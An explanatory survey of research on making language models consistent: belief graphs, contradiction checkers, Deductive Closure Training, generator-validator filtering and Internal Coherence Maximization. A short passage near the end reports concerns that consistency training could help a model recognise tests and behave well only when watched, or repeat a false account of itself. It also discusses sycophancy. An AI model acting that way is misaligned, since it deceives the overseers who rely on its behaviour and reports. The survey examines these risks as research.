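REFLEX turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for premises that would together entail it. For "giraffes give live birth", the model produced "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". REFLEX then queries the same model on whether each premise is true and whether the premises entail the conclusion, and records a confidence for every answer. It repeats the process for each premise, down to a fixed depth. The result is a *belief graph*, a network of statements and the rules that connect them.

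Before the solver runs, the program also adds each statement's negation, a constraint linking the two, and rules that favour marking exactly one option as correct. A REFLEX rule can combine several premises, which ConCoRD's pairwise comparisons can't do.

Kassner and colleagues used Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters, and tested it on three sets of science questions:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
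|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

The changes in accuracy amount to about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Consistency could rise so much more than accuracy because it covers every rule in the graph, while accuracy covers only the chosen option. A repair deep in the graph can therefore improve consistency without affecting accuracy. Much of the gain also came from making statements agree with their negations. When the researchers hid the negation rules from the solver, consistency on a development set fell from 96.1% to 90.4%. Hiding the premise rules lowered it only to 93.8%, and hiding the multiple-choice rules to 95.8%. The model also wrote and approved the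 premise rules itself, so a high consistency score partly means that its labels agree with its own rules, including any false ones.

### How many flagged contradictions are real?

A program that compares every pair among 20 statements makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons, and most pairs don't conflict. Suppose 3% of the pairs truly contradict each other, and a checker flags 90% of those and 5% of the other pairs.

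| Type of pair | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | 5.7 | 90% | 5.1 |
| No contradiction | 184.3 | 5% | 9.2 |
| Total | 190 | | 14.3 |

Only about 5 of the 14 flagged pairs, or 36%, are real contradictions, even though the checker classifies 95% of all pairs correctly. In general, if π is the share of pairs that truly contradict, r is the share of those that the checker catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then

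share of flags that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of flags that are correct to 74%. Adding more statements would probably lower that share. One hundred statements make 4,950 pairs, but only about 29 of those would be real contradictions if each statement still conflicted with as many others on average as before. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the checker would flag about 26 real contradictions and 246 false ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

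A false alarm does harm only if the model accepts both statements, but the model is more likely to do so for a false alarm than for a real contradiction. Suppose half of all statements are true, and the model accepts 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If a real contradiction has one true and one false member, the model accepts both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, assuming independent errors. For a false alarm between two statements chosen at random, the probability is 0.55 × 0.55 = 30%. In the twenty-statement example, only about one in four of the flags that force a change would then be a real contradiction.

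A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Running a second checker with the same error rates on the 14 flagged pairs would then leave about 4.6 real contradictions and 0.5 false ones. Two copies of one model would help much less because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Recent measurements

*LegalWiz* (2025) reports many false alarms in a test of contradiction detection in legal documents. An NLI model found 81.6% of the contradictions within a document, but only 37.3% of its flags were correct. A language model found 76.3% of them, and 74.4% of its flags were correct. Combining the two gave an F1 of 89.5, compared with about 51 for the NLI model alone and 75 for the language model alone. The share of correct flags depends on how common contradictions are, so it could be lower for a set of answers with few conflicts.

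NLI models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, cites scores above 90% on general benchmarks but 66% for one such model on questions about statute law. He looked for contradictions in the privacy policies of 238 companies, using NLI as a first screen and a majority vote of three language models as the final check. To reduce the number of comparisons, he first discarded pairs of statements that were not similar enough in meaning, which is common practice. When he later sent the discarded pairs to the three language models too, they confirmed contradictions at a similar rate, and the share of companies in the 2026 sample with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. No human expert checked the models' verdicts, so their accuracy is unknown.

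Recent language models detect contradictions well when given the relevant statements and a clear question. In *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for memory in conversations, all three models found every contradiction when they saw only the relevant parts of the conversation. The systems differed in how many false alarms they raised. Models do far worse when the task doesn't mention contradictions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave open-weight models contradictory premises in a true/false reasoning task. Five instruction-tuned models never detected the conflict, and two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, almost never did. Models trained for reasoning did better, but none detected it 95% of the time.

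Checking entailment is difficult too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models notice when a cited page doesn't support a legal claim. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case, but only 37% to 61% of the hardest errors in court opinions, where the citation named the right case but the wrong page. Models that caught more errors also rejected more valid citations. The models often treated a shared topic as support, and a checker that did the same would add false "if s then t" rules between statements that are only about the same subject.

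Even a perfect pairwise checker would miss some conflicts. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each vote yes or no, and a model claims that Ann and Ben voted differently, Ben and Carl voted differently, and Ann and Carl voted differently. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* proves that larger sets can have the same property. Its deletion method, QXR, therefore checks whole groups of claims and narrows each inconsistent group down to a minimal conflict.

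QXR worked better than asking the model to pick out a consistent set in one go. On sets of about 28 claims with two to six planted contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims when asked directly and 96% with QXR. Keeping every claim would have scored an F1 of about 92, based on the sets' average size and number of conflicts. Six of the seven models scored below that when asked directly, while all seven scored 96 or more with QXR. The advantage was less reliable on retrieved documents, where Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell from 88.2 to 87.0 with QXR, while the other four models tested improved. The study measured which claims survived but did not train a model on them.

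Better checking may also improve accuracy less when the answers are already good. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (Fortier-Dubois and Rosati, 2022) used NLI to compare candidate answers with a supplied passage. Average accuracy across nine multiple-choice datasets rose from 84.1% to 84.6%.

### Why constraints fail

Kassner and colleagues looked for faults in REFLEX's self-generated rules by examining 50 questions it had answered incorrectly. About 30% involved a missing rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a human can't survive the loss of a lung, because it had no rule that one lung is enough. Another 30% or so involved a false belief that the solver failed to correct. Incorrect rules, ambiguous statements and questions with several valid answers each accounted for about 10%. Because the sample includes only failures, it doesn't show what fraction of all the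 rules was wrong.

Some false rules are generalizations with exceptions, such as "a dog has a tail". Others arise because language models treat "some" as "all". From "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal", Entailer derived that spiders catch their prey with trickery. It similarly concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement.

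Ambiguous words can create a conflict between two statements that are both acceptable. For a question about which type of water reservoir "could always provide freshwater", the expected answer was mountain glaciers. The model assigned high confidence to the statement that glaciers won't always exist, so the solver rejected that option. Kassner and colleagues call this reading arguably correct, but it doesn't match the expected answer.

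Missing context has a similar effect. A prompt in the QXR study presents "Paris has 2 million people" and "Paris has 10 million people" as contradictory, but one figure could describe the city and the other its metropolitan area. Brackin's privacy policies contain many such pairs. "We do not sell your personal information" and a statement about disclosing data to advertising partners can both be literally true, although together they mislead the reader. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) has models write explanations that reconcile sentence pairs labeled contradictory in a dataset. To choose an NLI judge, the study used only examples on which at least 80% of 100 annotators agreed. Accuracy on such clear cases can overstate a judge's accuracy on disputed ones.

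Rewording can also change a statement before it is checked. ConCoRD's converter changed "competing paradigms" to "a competing paradigm" in an answer about Kuhn's view of science. In the image task, the program treated "sky" and "in sky" as different answers, although they meant the same thing. Negations carry a similar risk. "Some birds can fly" and "some birds can't fly" are both true, so a rule that treats them as opposites and requires different labels would force one error.

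A solver can help find bad rules. When several confident answers conflict with one rule, REFLEX may discard the rule instead of changing an answer. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a language model translates a problem into formal constraints. If no solution exists, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the model uses that set and the original text to revise its translation. This can expose a false rule only if the rule causes a visible failure. If a false rule is consistent with all the others, a solution still exists and the solver finds no conflict.

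When one model supplies both answers and rules, the main danger is that its confident mistakes can overturn a correct answer. Entailer correctly rejected the statement that river deltas are a type of water reservoir that could always provide freshwater. But it was also confident in two false premises, that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide freshwater, and the solver changed the correct answer to match them. REFLEX had prompted the model to verify each premise, but the model repeated its mistakes with high confidence.

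## What does a model learn from repaired labels?

In the river delta example, the solver replaced a correct answer with a false one. A model trained on that label would probably learn the mistake. How often this happens depends on what the researcher does with the answers the solver would change.

### Flip, drop or reweight

The researcher has four options, shown here for the pine statements, where the solver rejects "vertebrate".

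| Choice | Training labels for the pine | Cost in coverage | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the label | Tree true, plant true, vertebrate false | None | Every wrong flip |
| Drop the label | Tree true, plant true | The changed answers | None |
| Drop the group | None | Correct answers too | None |
| Reweight | Tree 93%, plant 98%, vertebrate 1% | None | Wrong flips, but with less weight when in doubt |

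ConCoRD's flips corrected 723 of Macaw-3B's wrong answers and made 277 right answers wrong. Dropping all 1,000 answers instead would remove the same 723 errors without adding any, so the training set would have 277 fewer errors than with flipping, but also 1,000 fewer examples.

The model could learn something new from the examples whose answers the solver would flip. If the researcher drops them, the remaining labels are all the model's own answers. Training on those labels can make the model more confident in those answers, but it can correct the dropped ones only through generalization.

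If the program drops the whole group, it doesn't have to identify which answer is wrong, but it discards most large groups. If each of ten statements has an independent 10% chance of causing a contradiction, only about 35% of groups are free of contradictions.

The percentages in the last row come from adding up the probabilities of the consistent labelings. They serve as *soft labels*, which train the model toward a probability instead of "true" or "false". Their accuracy depends on the confidences used to compute them.

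### Posterior regularization

Training on reweighted labels is older than large language models. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues proposed a general method for training models with few or no gold labels in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (2010). The method finds the distribution over labelings that is closest to the model's own while satisfying the constraints, then trains the model towards it.

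Let p be the model's distribution over labelings y, θ its weights and q a distribution that satisfies the constraints. The usual measure of the distance between q and p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

If L(θ) is the ordinary training objective and Q is the set of distributions that satisfy the constraints, the method maximizes

L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p), with q in Q

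*KGNN* (2022) applies the method to classifying graphs and alternates between two steps. The projection step holds the model fixed and finds the closest q in Q. The training step holds q fixed and changes θ to increase L(θ) + Σ q(y) log p(y).

Suppose the model gives "a pine is a plant" a probability of 0.9 and "a pine is a vertebrate" a probability of 0.7, and treats the two as independent. The only constraint is that they can't both be true.

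| Plant | Vertebrate | Model's probability | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.63 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| false | true | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| false | false | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With a hard constraint, the projection removes the forbidden row and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to one. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (2012) derives this result in a more general setting. The soft labels become 0.73 for "plant" and 0.19 for "vertebrate". The label for the correct answer falls too, because the contradiction counts against both statements. Adding "a pine is a tree", with a probability of 0.95, raises the label for "plant" to 0.98.

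Ganchev and colleagues require the constraints to hold only on average, which allows exceptions. If the rule allowed a 5% chance that both statements are true, the labels would be 0.74 and 0.23.

*Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021) treats ordinary self-training as a special case in which q puts all its weight on the most probable answer. In this example, that means training the model on "plant" as true and "vertebrate" as false. A MaxSAT solver with log-odds weights would return the same labels. These hard labels don't reflect the 27% chance that at least one is wrong.

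*Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (2017) objects that the constraints apply to q, not to the model itself. A model can therefore still violate the constraints after training if it doesn't get close enough to q.

### Deductive Closure Training

A set of statements is deductively closed if it contains everything that follows from its members. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tried to move a language model closer to this ideal by training it on repaired labels. The method, DCT, has five steps:

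1. Collect *seed* statements, either by asking the model for them or from a trusted source.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies or contradicts. An optional "double-check" asks the model whether each relation really holds and discards the statement if it doesn't confirm this.
3. Estimate the probability that each statement is true from the model's probabilities for "true" and "false".
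4. Choose the most probable consistent labeling.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true. For fact-checking, rejected statements also become examples with the answer "false".

Step 4 doesn't need a solver, because the constraints link each generated statement only to its seed. Accepting the seed forces every implication to be true and every contradiction to be false. Rejecting it leaves the other statements free to take whichever value is more probable. If s is the probability of the seed, aᵢ that of an implication and cⱼ that of a contradiction, the program compares

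accept: s × ∏ aᵢ × ∏ (1 − cⱼ)

reject: (1 − s) × ∏ max(aᵢ, 1 − aᵢ) × ∏ max(cⱼ, 1 − cⱼ)

Suppose the seed is "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", which has a probability of 0.6. The model writes one implication, "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", which has a probability of 0.2, and one contradiction, "Hirohito was emperor after Meiji", which has a probability of 0.9. Accepting the seed scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 and rejecting it scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288, so the program flips the seed to false.

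DCT flips labels like this only when the seeds come from the model. When the seeds come from a trusted source, Akyürek and colleagues treat them as true and drop any generated statement that conflicts with them.

They tested the method with Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. The table shows accuracy on 1,371 claims, averaged over three runs.

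| Seeds | Method | Generated statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompt with four labeled examples, no training | – | 71.7 |
| From the model | Train on seeds only | 93 | 80.0 |
| | Full DCT | 586 | 83.5 |
| | DCT without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5 |
| | DCT with double-check | 313 | 83.7 |
| 20 trusted claims | Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 77.2 |
| | DCT | 40 | 80.6 |
| | DCT with double-check | 14 | 81.7 |
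| Both sources | Combined training data | 586 | 84.9 |

Without trusted seeds, DCT raised accuracy by nearly 12 points. The consistency step accounts for 6 of those points when compared with training on the same generated statements without repair. But training on the seeds alone reached 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the best result in its group. Some of the improvement may also come from practice with the task, since fine-tuning on 20 labeled claims raised accuracy by 5.5 points without repair. The runs also used some labels, because the prompt used to estimate probabilities contains a few labeled examples.

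The runs with trusted seeds had much less data, with at most 40 generated statements, but DCT still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.4 to 4.5 points. Adding the data from the model's own seeds improved results further, so the two sources seem to complement each other.

Another experiment generated the training statements from the test claims, without using their labels. Training on 6,026 related claims gave an accuracy of 84.5%. Adding their implications and contradictions brought the total to 28,711 statements but lowered accuracy to 80.3%. A second check by the same model then halved the total and raised accuracy to 85.5%. False rules can therefore lower a trained model's accuracy, and the second check removed enough of them to help. Repairing the model's answers to the test claims without any training gave only 77.7%, perhaps because training combines evidence from many claims.

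Akyürek and colleagues also measured coherence, using 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland".

| Method | Both labeled true (%) | Both labeled false (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| DCT, contradictions only | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 |
| Full DCT | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 |

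The paper doesn't include the middle column, but the values follow from its reported accuracy, since a pair with exactly one correct label must have received the same label twice. DCT made the model accept two conflicting claims much less often, but the model also rejected both more often, so the share of pairs with the same label twice fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. The model became more accurate, but it also learned to answer "false" more readily.

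The paper proves that training of this kind can improve accuracy. The proof assumes that at least 80% of the seed answers are correct, and that seeing a correct seed answer raises the model's chance of answering a related question correctly from 0.5 to at least 0.625. The correct seeds alone then contribute at least 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and any right answers that follow from wrong seeds raise the total above the original 0.5. A model trained on the results therefore does better than before. However, the proof leaves out the consistency step, so it gives a reason why self-generated examples might help, but not why repairing them would.

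DCT goes only one step from each seed, whereas Internal Coherence Maximization, a later method, searches for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. Akyürek and colleagues warn that DCT may preserve false beliefs in some subjects without their tests detecting it.

### Training on answers that pass the model's own check

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, used this kind of contradiction to filter training data. The model answered a question under one prompt, the generator, and judged that answer under another, the validator. The researchers dropped every pair of responses that disagreed and fine-tuned the model on both halves of the remaining pairs, without using gold labels.

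A validator could agree with every answer by always saying "correct". To prevent this, the researchers either ask the generator for both a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, or have the validator choose between two options in random order.

They tested Alpaca-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, on six tasks: two kinds of arithmetic, trivia, rewriting text in a given style, replying safely to harmful questions, and following the more important of two conflicting instructions. After each round, they collected new answers from the trained model, filtered them, and trained the original model again. The table shows simple averages over the six tasks. Some generator scores are GPT-4 grades rather than accuracies.

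| Training | Consistency (%) | Generator score | Validator accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| On all pairs, unfiltered | 63.4 | 64.2 | 81.1 |
| Filtered, round 1 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 87.2 |
| Filtered, round 2 | 93.0 | 77.5 | 88.3 |
| Filtered, round 3 | 94.1 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

The improvement depended on the filter, since training on all the pairs barely changed anything. Most of the improvement came in the first round. In the third, consistency rose again while the generator got worse. On the harder arithmetic task, the generator's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.1% in the first round and was back down to 47.5% in the third, although consistency reached 97.0%. Using consistency to decide when to stop would therefore have meant training for too long.

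Li and colleagues attribute the gains to better data. On the trivia questions, the share of exactly correct answers was 10% higher among the consistent pairs than among the rest. They add that if either the generator or the validator is much stronger than the other, the consistent pairs mostly reflect the stronger one, so only the weaker one improves. The trivia results fit this explanation, since validator accuracy rose by 4 points over three rounds and generator accuracy by only 1, slightly less than with unfiltered training.

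The filter also reduces coverage. About a third of the pairs failed it at the start, and about half failed on the task with conflicting instructions. An alternative is to keep every pair, put a tag in front marking it as consistent or inconsistent, and query the trained model with the "consistent" tag. This raised consistency to only 69.1%, compared with 85.9% after one round of filtering.

Results were weaker for Alpaca-7B, a smaller model. On the rewriting task, consistency rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but the generator's score fell from 61.2 to 59.8. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's initial answers and judgments were not good enough for agreement between them to be informative.

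A model can misjudge its own answer even when the answer is right. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open model judged its own answers correctly only 64.6% of the time, averaged over four datasets. The researchers therefore trained a detector to recognize wrong judgments as well as wrong answers. The detector improves the check, but it still needs trusted data because it relies on gold labels.

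### Does a correction carry over to its consequences?

A model that learns that vipers are vertebrates should also conclude that vipers have brains. If corrections spread in this way, a few labels could fix or damage many answers, depending on whether the labels are correct.

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested this with models of about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained the models to label statements true or false, then adjusted the weights to correct one wrong answer at a time. Almost every correction worked. The models then correctly labeled 72% to 76% of the statements entailed by the corrected ones, up from 58% before the correction, so the correction accounted for at most 17 points. After ten corrections in a row, they correctly labeled only 49% to 61% of entailed statements, and their accuracy on other statements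 had fallen by 5 to 15 points.

The models were also poor at reasoning backwards. They denied that something was a vertebrate in only 16.5% of the cases where they denied that it had a property every vertebrate has. Changing one answer often affected unrelated ones. In a set of 8,642 statements, the most disruptive 5% of changes each turned at least 2,752 correct answers into wrong ones. Hase and colleagues could see no reason why particular statements were connected.

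Akyürek and colleagues found similar limits in a much larger model, along with a partial remedy. They gave Llama-2-7B new facts as trusted seeds, then asked questions that required combining a new fact with other information. For example, a model told that a country has a new prime minister should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. The facts in this test are deliberately false, so a high score means that the model has learned what follows from them, not that its answers are true.

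| Training data | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| DCT, simple implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, implications that draw on background facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Writing out the consequences helped a lot with ten facts but much less with a thousand. For comparison, a system that looked up the new facts in an external memory scored 15.3%, 12.1% and 11.4%.

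Another test examined the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail when asked about "B is A". After training on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered only 2.2% of reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. DCT raised this to 48.3%, although accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On two other sets, which linked people to descriptions, DCT reached only 10.7% and 15.7% in the reverse direction.

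In these experiments, training on a corrected label changed the model's answers about its logical consequences mainly when those consequences were also training examples. A researcher who corrects one label therefore shouldn't expect training to correct related answers by itself. This also limits the damage from wrongly flipping a label, unless the method adds the flipped label's consequences to the training data, as DCT does.

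General habits may spread more easily than individual facts. After generator-validator training on one set of trivia questions, Alpaca-30B's consistency on a different set rose from 71.4% to 86.1%. Li and colleagues found similar increases for writing styles and types of harmful question not in the training data. These figures measure agreement between the model's answers and its judgments of them, so they don't show that the answers to the new questions became more accurate.

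### The case for optimizing consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency directly. Standard training scores each answer separately, but some failures are visible only when someone compares answers. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Each reply may look reasonable on its own, but the model's answer to the same question changes when the user states a different opinion.

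They propose a function φ that scores a set of questions and answers together. It is 0 if the answers stand in the required relation and −1 if they don't. For sycophancy, the required relation is that answers have the same meaning when the questions differ only in the user's stated opinion. For facts, it is that the answers respect entailments and contradictions. Training then maximizes

L(θ) + λ × (average value of φ)

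where L(θ) is an ordinary training objective and λ sets the weight of consistency. A developer could also impose φ as a hard constraint, usually by discarding inconsistent answers when the model is used, or apply posterior regularization. Pres and colleagues compare DCT to a single round of posterior regularization and describe generator-validator training as fine-tuning on a consistent subset. Their contribution is this common framework, and the evidence that it works comes from earlier studies.

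They warn that a model can satisfy φ with trivial solutions, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict anything. The increase in pairs that DCT's model labeled "both false" may be a mild case of this. They recommend combining consistency training with a standard objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. An objective based on gold labels adds information about which answers are correct, but it requires the data that repaired labels are meant to replace. Penalizing drift avoids that requirement but also keeps the model close to its original mistakes.

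One objection Pres and colleagues answer is that their proposal only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to define φ and collect related questions. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than producing consistent answers, so language models can do the judging. The evidence on contradiction checkers only partly supports this, because false alarms remain common and DCT lost accuracy when trained on relations that nobody had double-checked.

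Another objection is that consistency may make models rigid on tasks where the right answer depends on context. Pres and colleagues accept that this is unresolved. They argue that in high-stakes uses, a model that explains its own behaviour consistently would be worth some loss of accuracy because people could audit it. They also address the objection that hand-designed structure has often lost out to larger models and more data, replying that their constraints apply to a model's outputs and do not change its architecture.

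Pres and colleagues also consider risks to safety. People who judge consistency from a model's explanations may reward explanations that merely sound plausible. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might also lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, though they still want separate tests for deception. That reply assumes the training produces accurate self-descriptions, but a model could also become consistent by giving the same false account of itself every time. They acknowledge that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty, and they cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

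## Can a model label a whole training set by searching for coherence?

Unlike Deductive Closure Training, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole dataset together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. They think such a model already has concepts like mathematical correctness, so fine-tuning only has to bring them out. They call this *unsupervised elicitation*. Each example is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and its label is "True" or "False".

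### What the score rewards

ICM gives every labeled dataset D a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the pairs of labels that violate a constraint, and α sets the balance between the two terms. P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples)

To compute one term of the sum, the program puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt and reads the probability the model gives label yᵢ for example xᵢ. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which is likely when one concept explains them all.

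Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. The paper gives no probabilities for this example, but suppose they were as follows, with α at 50, the paper's usual starting value:

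| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label given the rest | Mutual predictability | Inconsistent pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| false, false, false, false | 0.97 | −0.12 | 2 | −10.1 |

The top row is the correct labeling. The second row reverses it and is equally orderly, but it contradicts what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The third row follows no single concept. The bottom row has the highest score because a list of identical labels is very easy to continue. The formula counts each inconsistent pair twice, once in each order, but the resulting penalty of 4 is too small to matter.

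The numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Maximizing the score alone left many inconsistencies, so they added a separate repair step to the search.

### How the search works

A dataset of 2,560 examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labelings, far too many to compare. ICM therefore builds up the labels gradually:

1. Label eight examples at random and repair any inconsistencies.
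2. Pick another example. It may already have a label, but the program favours unlabeled examples that share a constraint with labeled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of all the current labels.
4. If two labels now conflict, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).

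The last step resembles *simulated annealing*, a search method that accepts some bad changes early on so that it doesn't get stuck. The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth round, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 drops from 61% to 2%.

The program makes the repair before it compares scores, so a correct new label can overturn an earlier mistake. If it compared scores first, it might reject the new label simply for disagreeing with the old one. This order seems to make the search fairly robust. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately. But starting with no labels gave results near chance, and starting with random labels on every example often trapped the search in a poor solution.

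All the labeled examples have to fit into one prompt, which is impractical for long texts. For larger jobs, Wen and colleagues use a variant that needs less compute. It starts from the model's own answers and splits the dataset into parts. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the parts but one, and the copy relabels the remaining part. In each group of linked statements, the program then finds the label with the highest confidence and changes the others to agree with it.

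This repair ignores most of the evidence that a MaxSAT solver would use. Suppose one solution to a mathematics problem ends in 15 and the model accepts it with probability 0.8, while three other solutions end in 16 and the model accepts each with probability 0.75. The repair marks 15 as correct. A solver using log-odds as weights would choose 16, because the three solutions ending in 16 have a total weight of 3.30 and the one ending in 15 has a weight of 1.39. The two methods agree on simple pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

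### Results against gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models, using three benchmarks and a fourth task. For GSM8K, the model judges whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. For the Alpaca dataset, the model judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from each source.

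| Task | Gold labels (%) | Human labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | ICM labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it beat human labels by 2.5 points, but each pair's human label came from a single annotator, while the test labels were the majority view of four annotators. This suggests that ICM's labels were better than one annotator's, but not necessarily better than careful human judgment.

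On the blog task, five human annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 53.8% of their training labels and 60% of their test labels were correct.

In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used the variant that needs less computation to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They fine-tuned that model on the labels to create a *reward model*, which scores replies, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants equally on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, perhaps because the human labels were especially good for those subjects.

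With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets, its accuracy was 0.66, while most of the others were near chance. ICM did better when human labels were scarce, and training on 5,000 of its labels beat training on 512 human ones by 6%.

In their 2025 announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues first made a stronger claim, that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. The revised paper instead reports the Sonnet result, in which the two assistants tie.

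### What logic contributes

When Wen and colleagues removed the constraints, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately. Across tasks, the best runs without constraints were often about as good as the best runs with them, but the results varied more. Wen and colleagues therefore credit mutual predictability with most of the gain. They say the constraints mainly block trivial solutions, whereas the many rules in *BeliefBank* gave the solver evidence about which of the contradictory answers was wrong.

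The constraint for GSM8K and TruthfulQA is that two different answers to a question can't both be true. This is reasonable for math problems with one numerical answer, but it doesn't hold on TruthfulQA. The paper's sample question asks for "some cities that get less rainfall than Boston", which has many correct answers. The constraint also allows the trivial solution of labeling every answer false, since then no two answers are labeled true.

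The experiments seem to have used a different rule, which raises a more serious problem. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined ICM in 2026 and reported that its consistency check for TruthfulQA used the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. One example asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong, so the check forces all three to share a label. If the model confidently labels Rome as false, the check then supplies the correct label for the other two, even if the model couldn't have labeled them correctly by itself.

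This leak can be large. Suppose a question has five answers and the model judges each one correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If the check reduces the five judgments to a single choice and the majority decides, all five labels are correct 84% of the time, so average label accuracy rises from 70% to 84% although the model has learned nothing. The TruthfulQA result therefore isn't fully unsupervised. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since removing the consistency check caused only a moderate fall.

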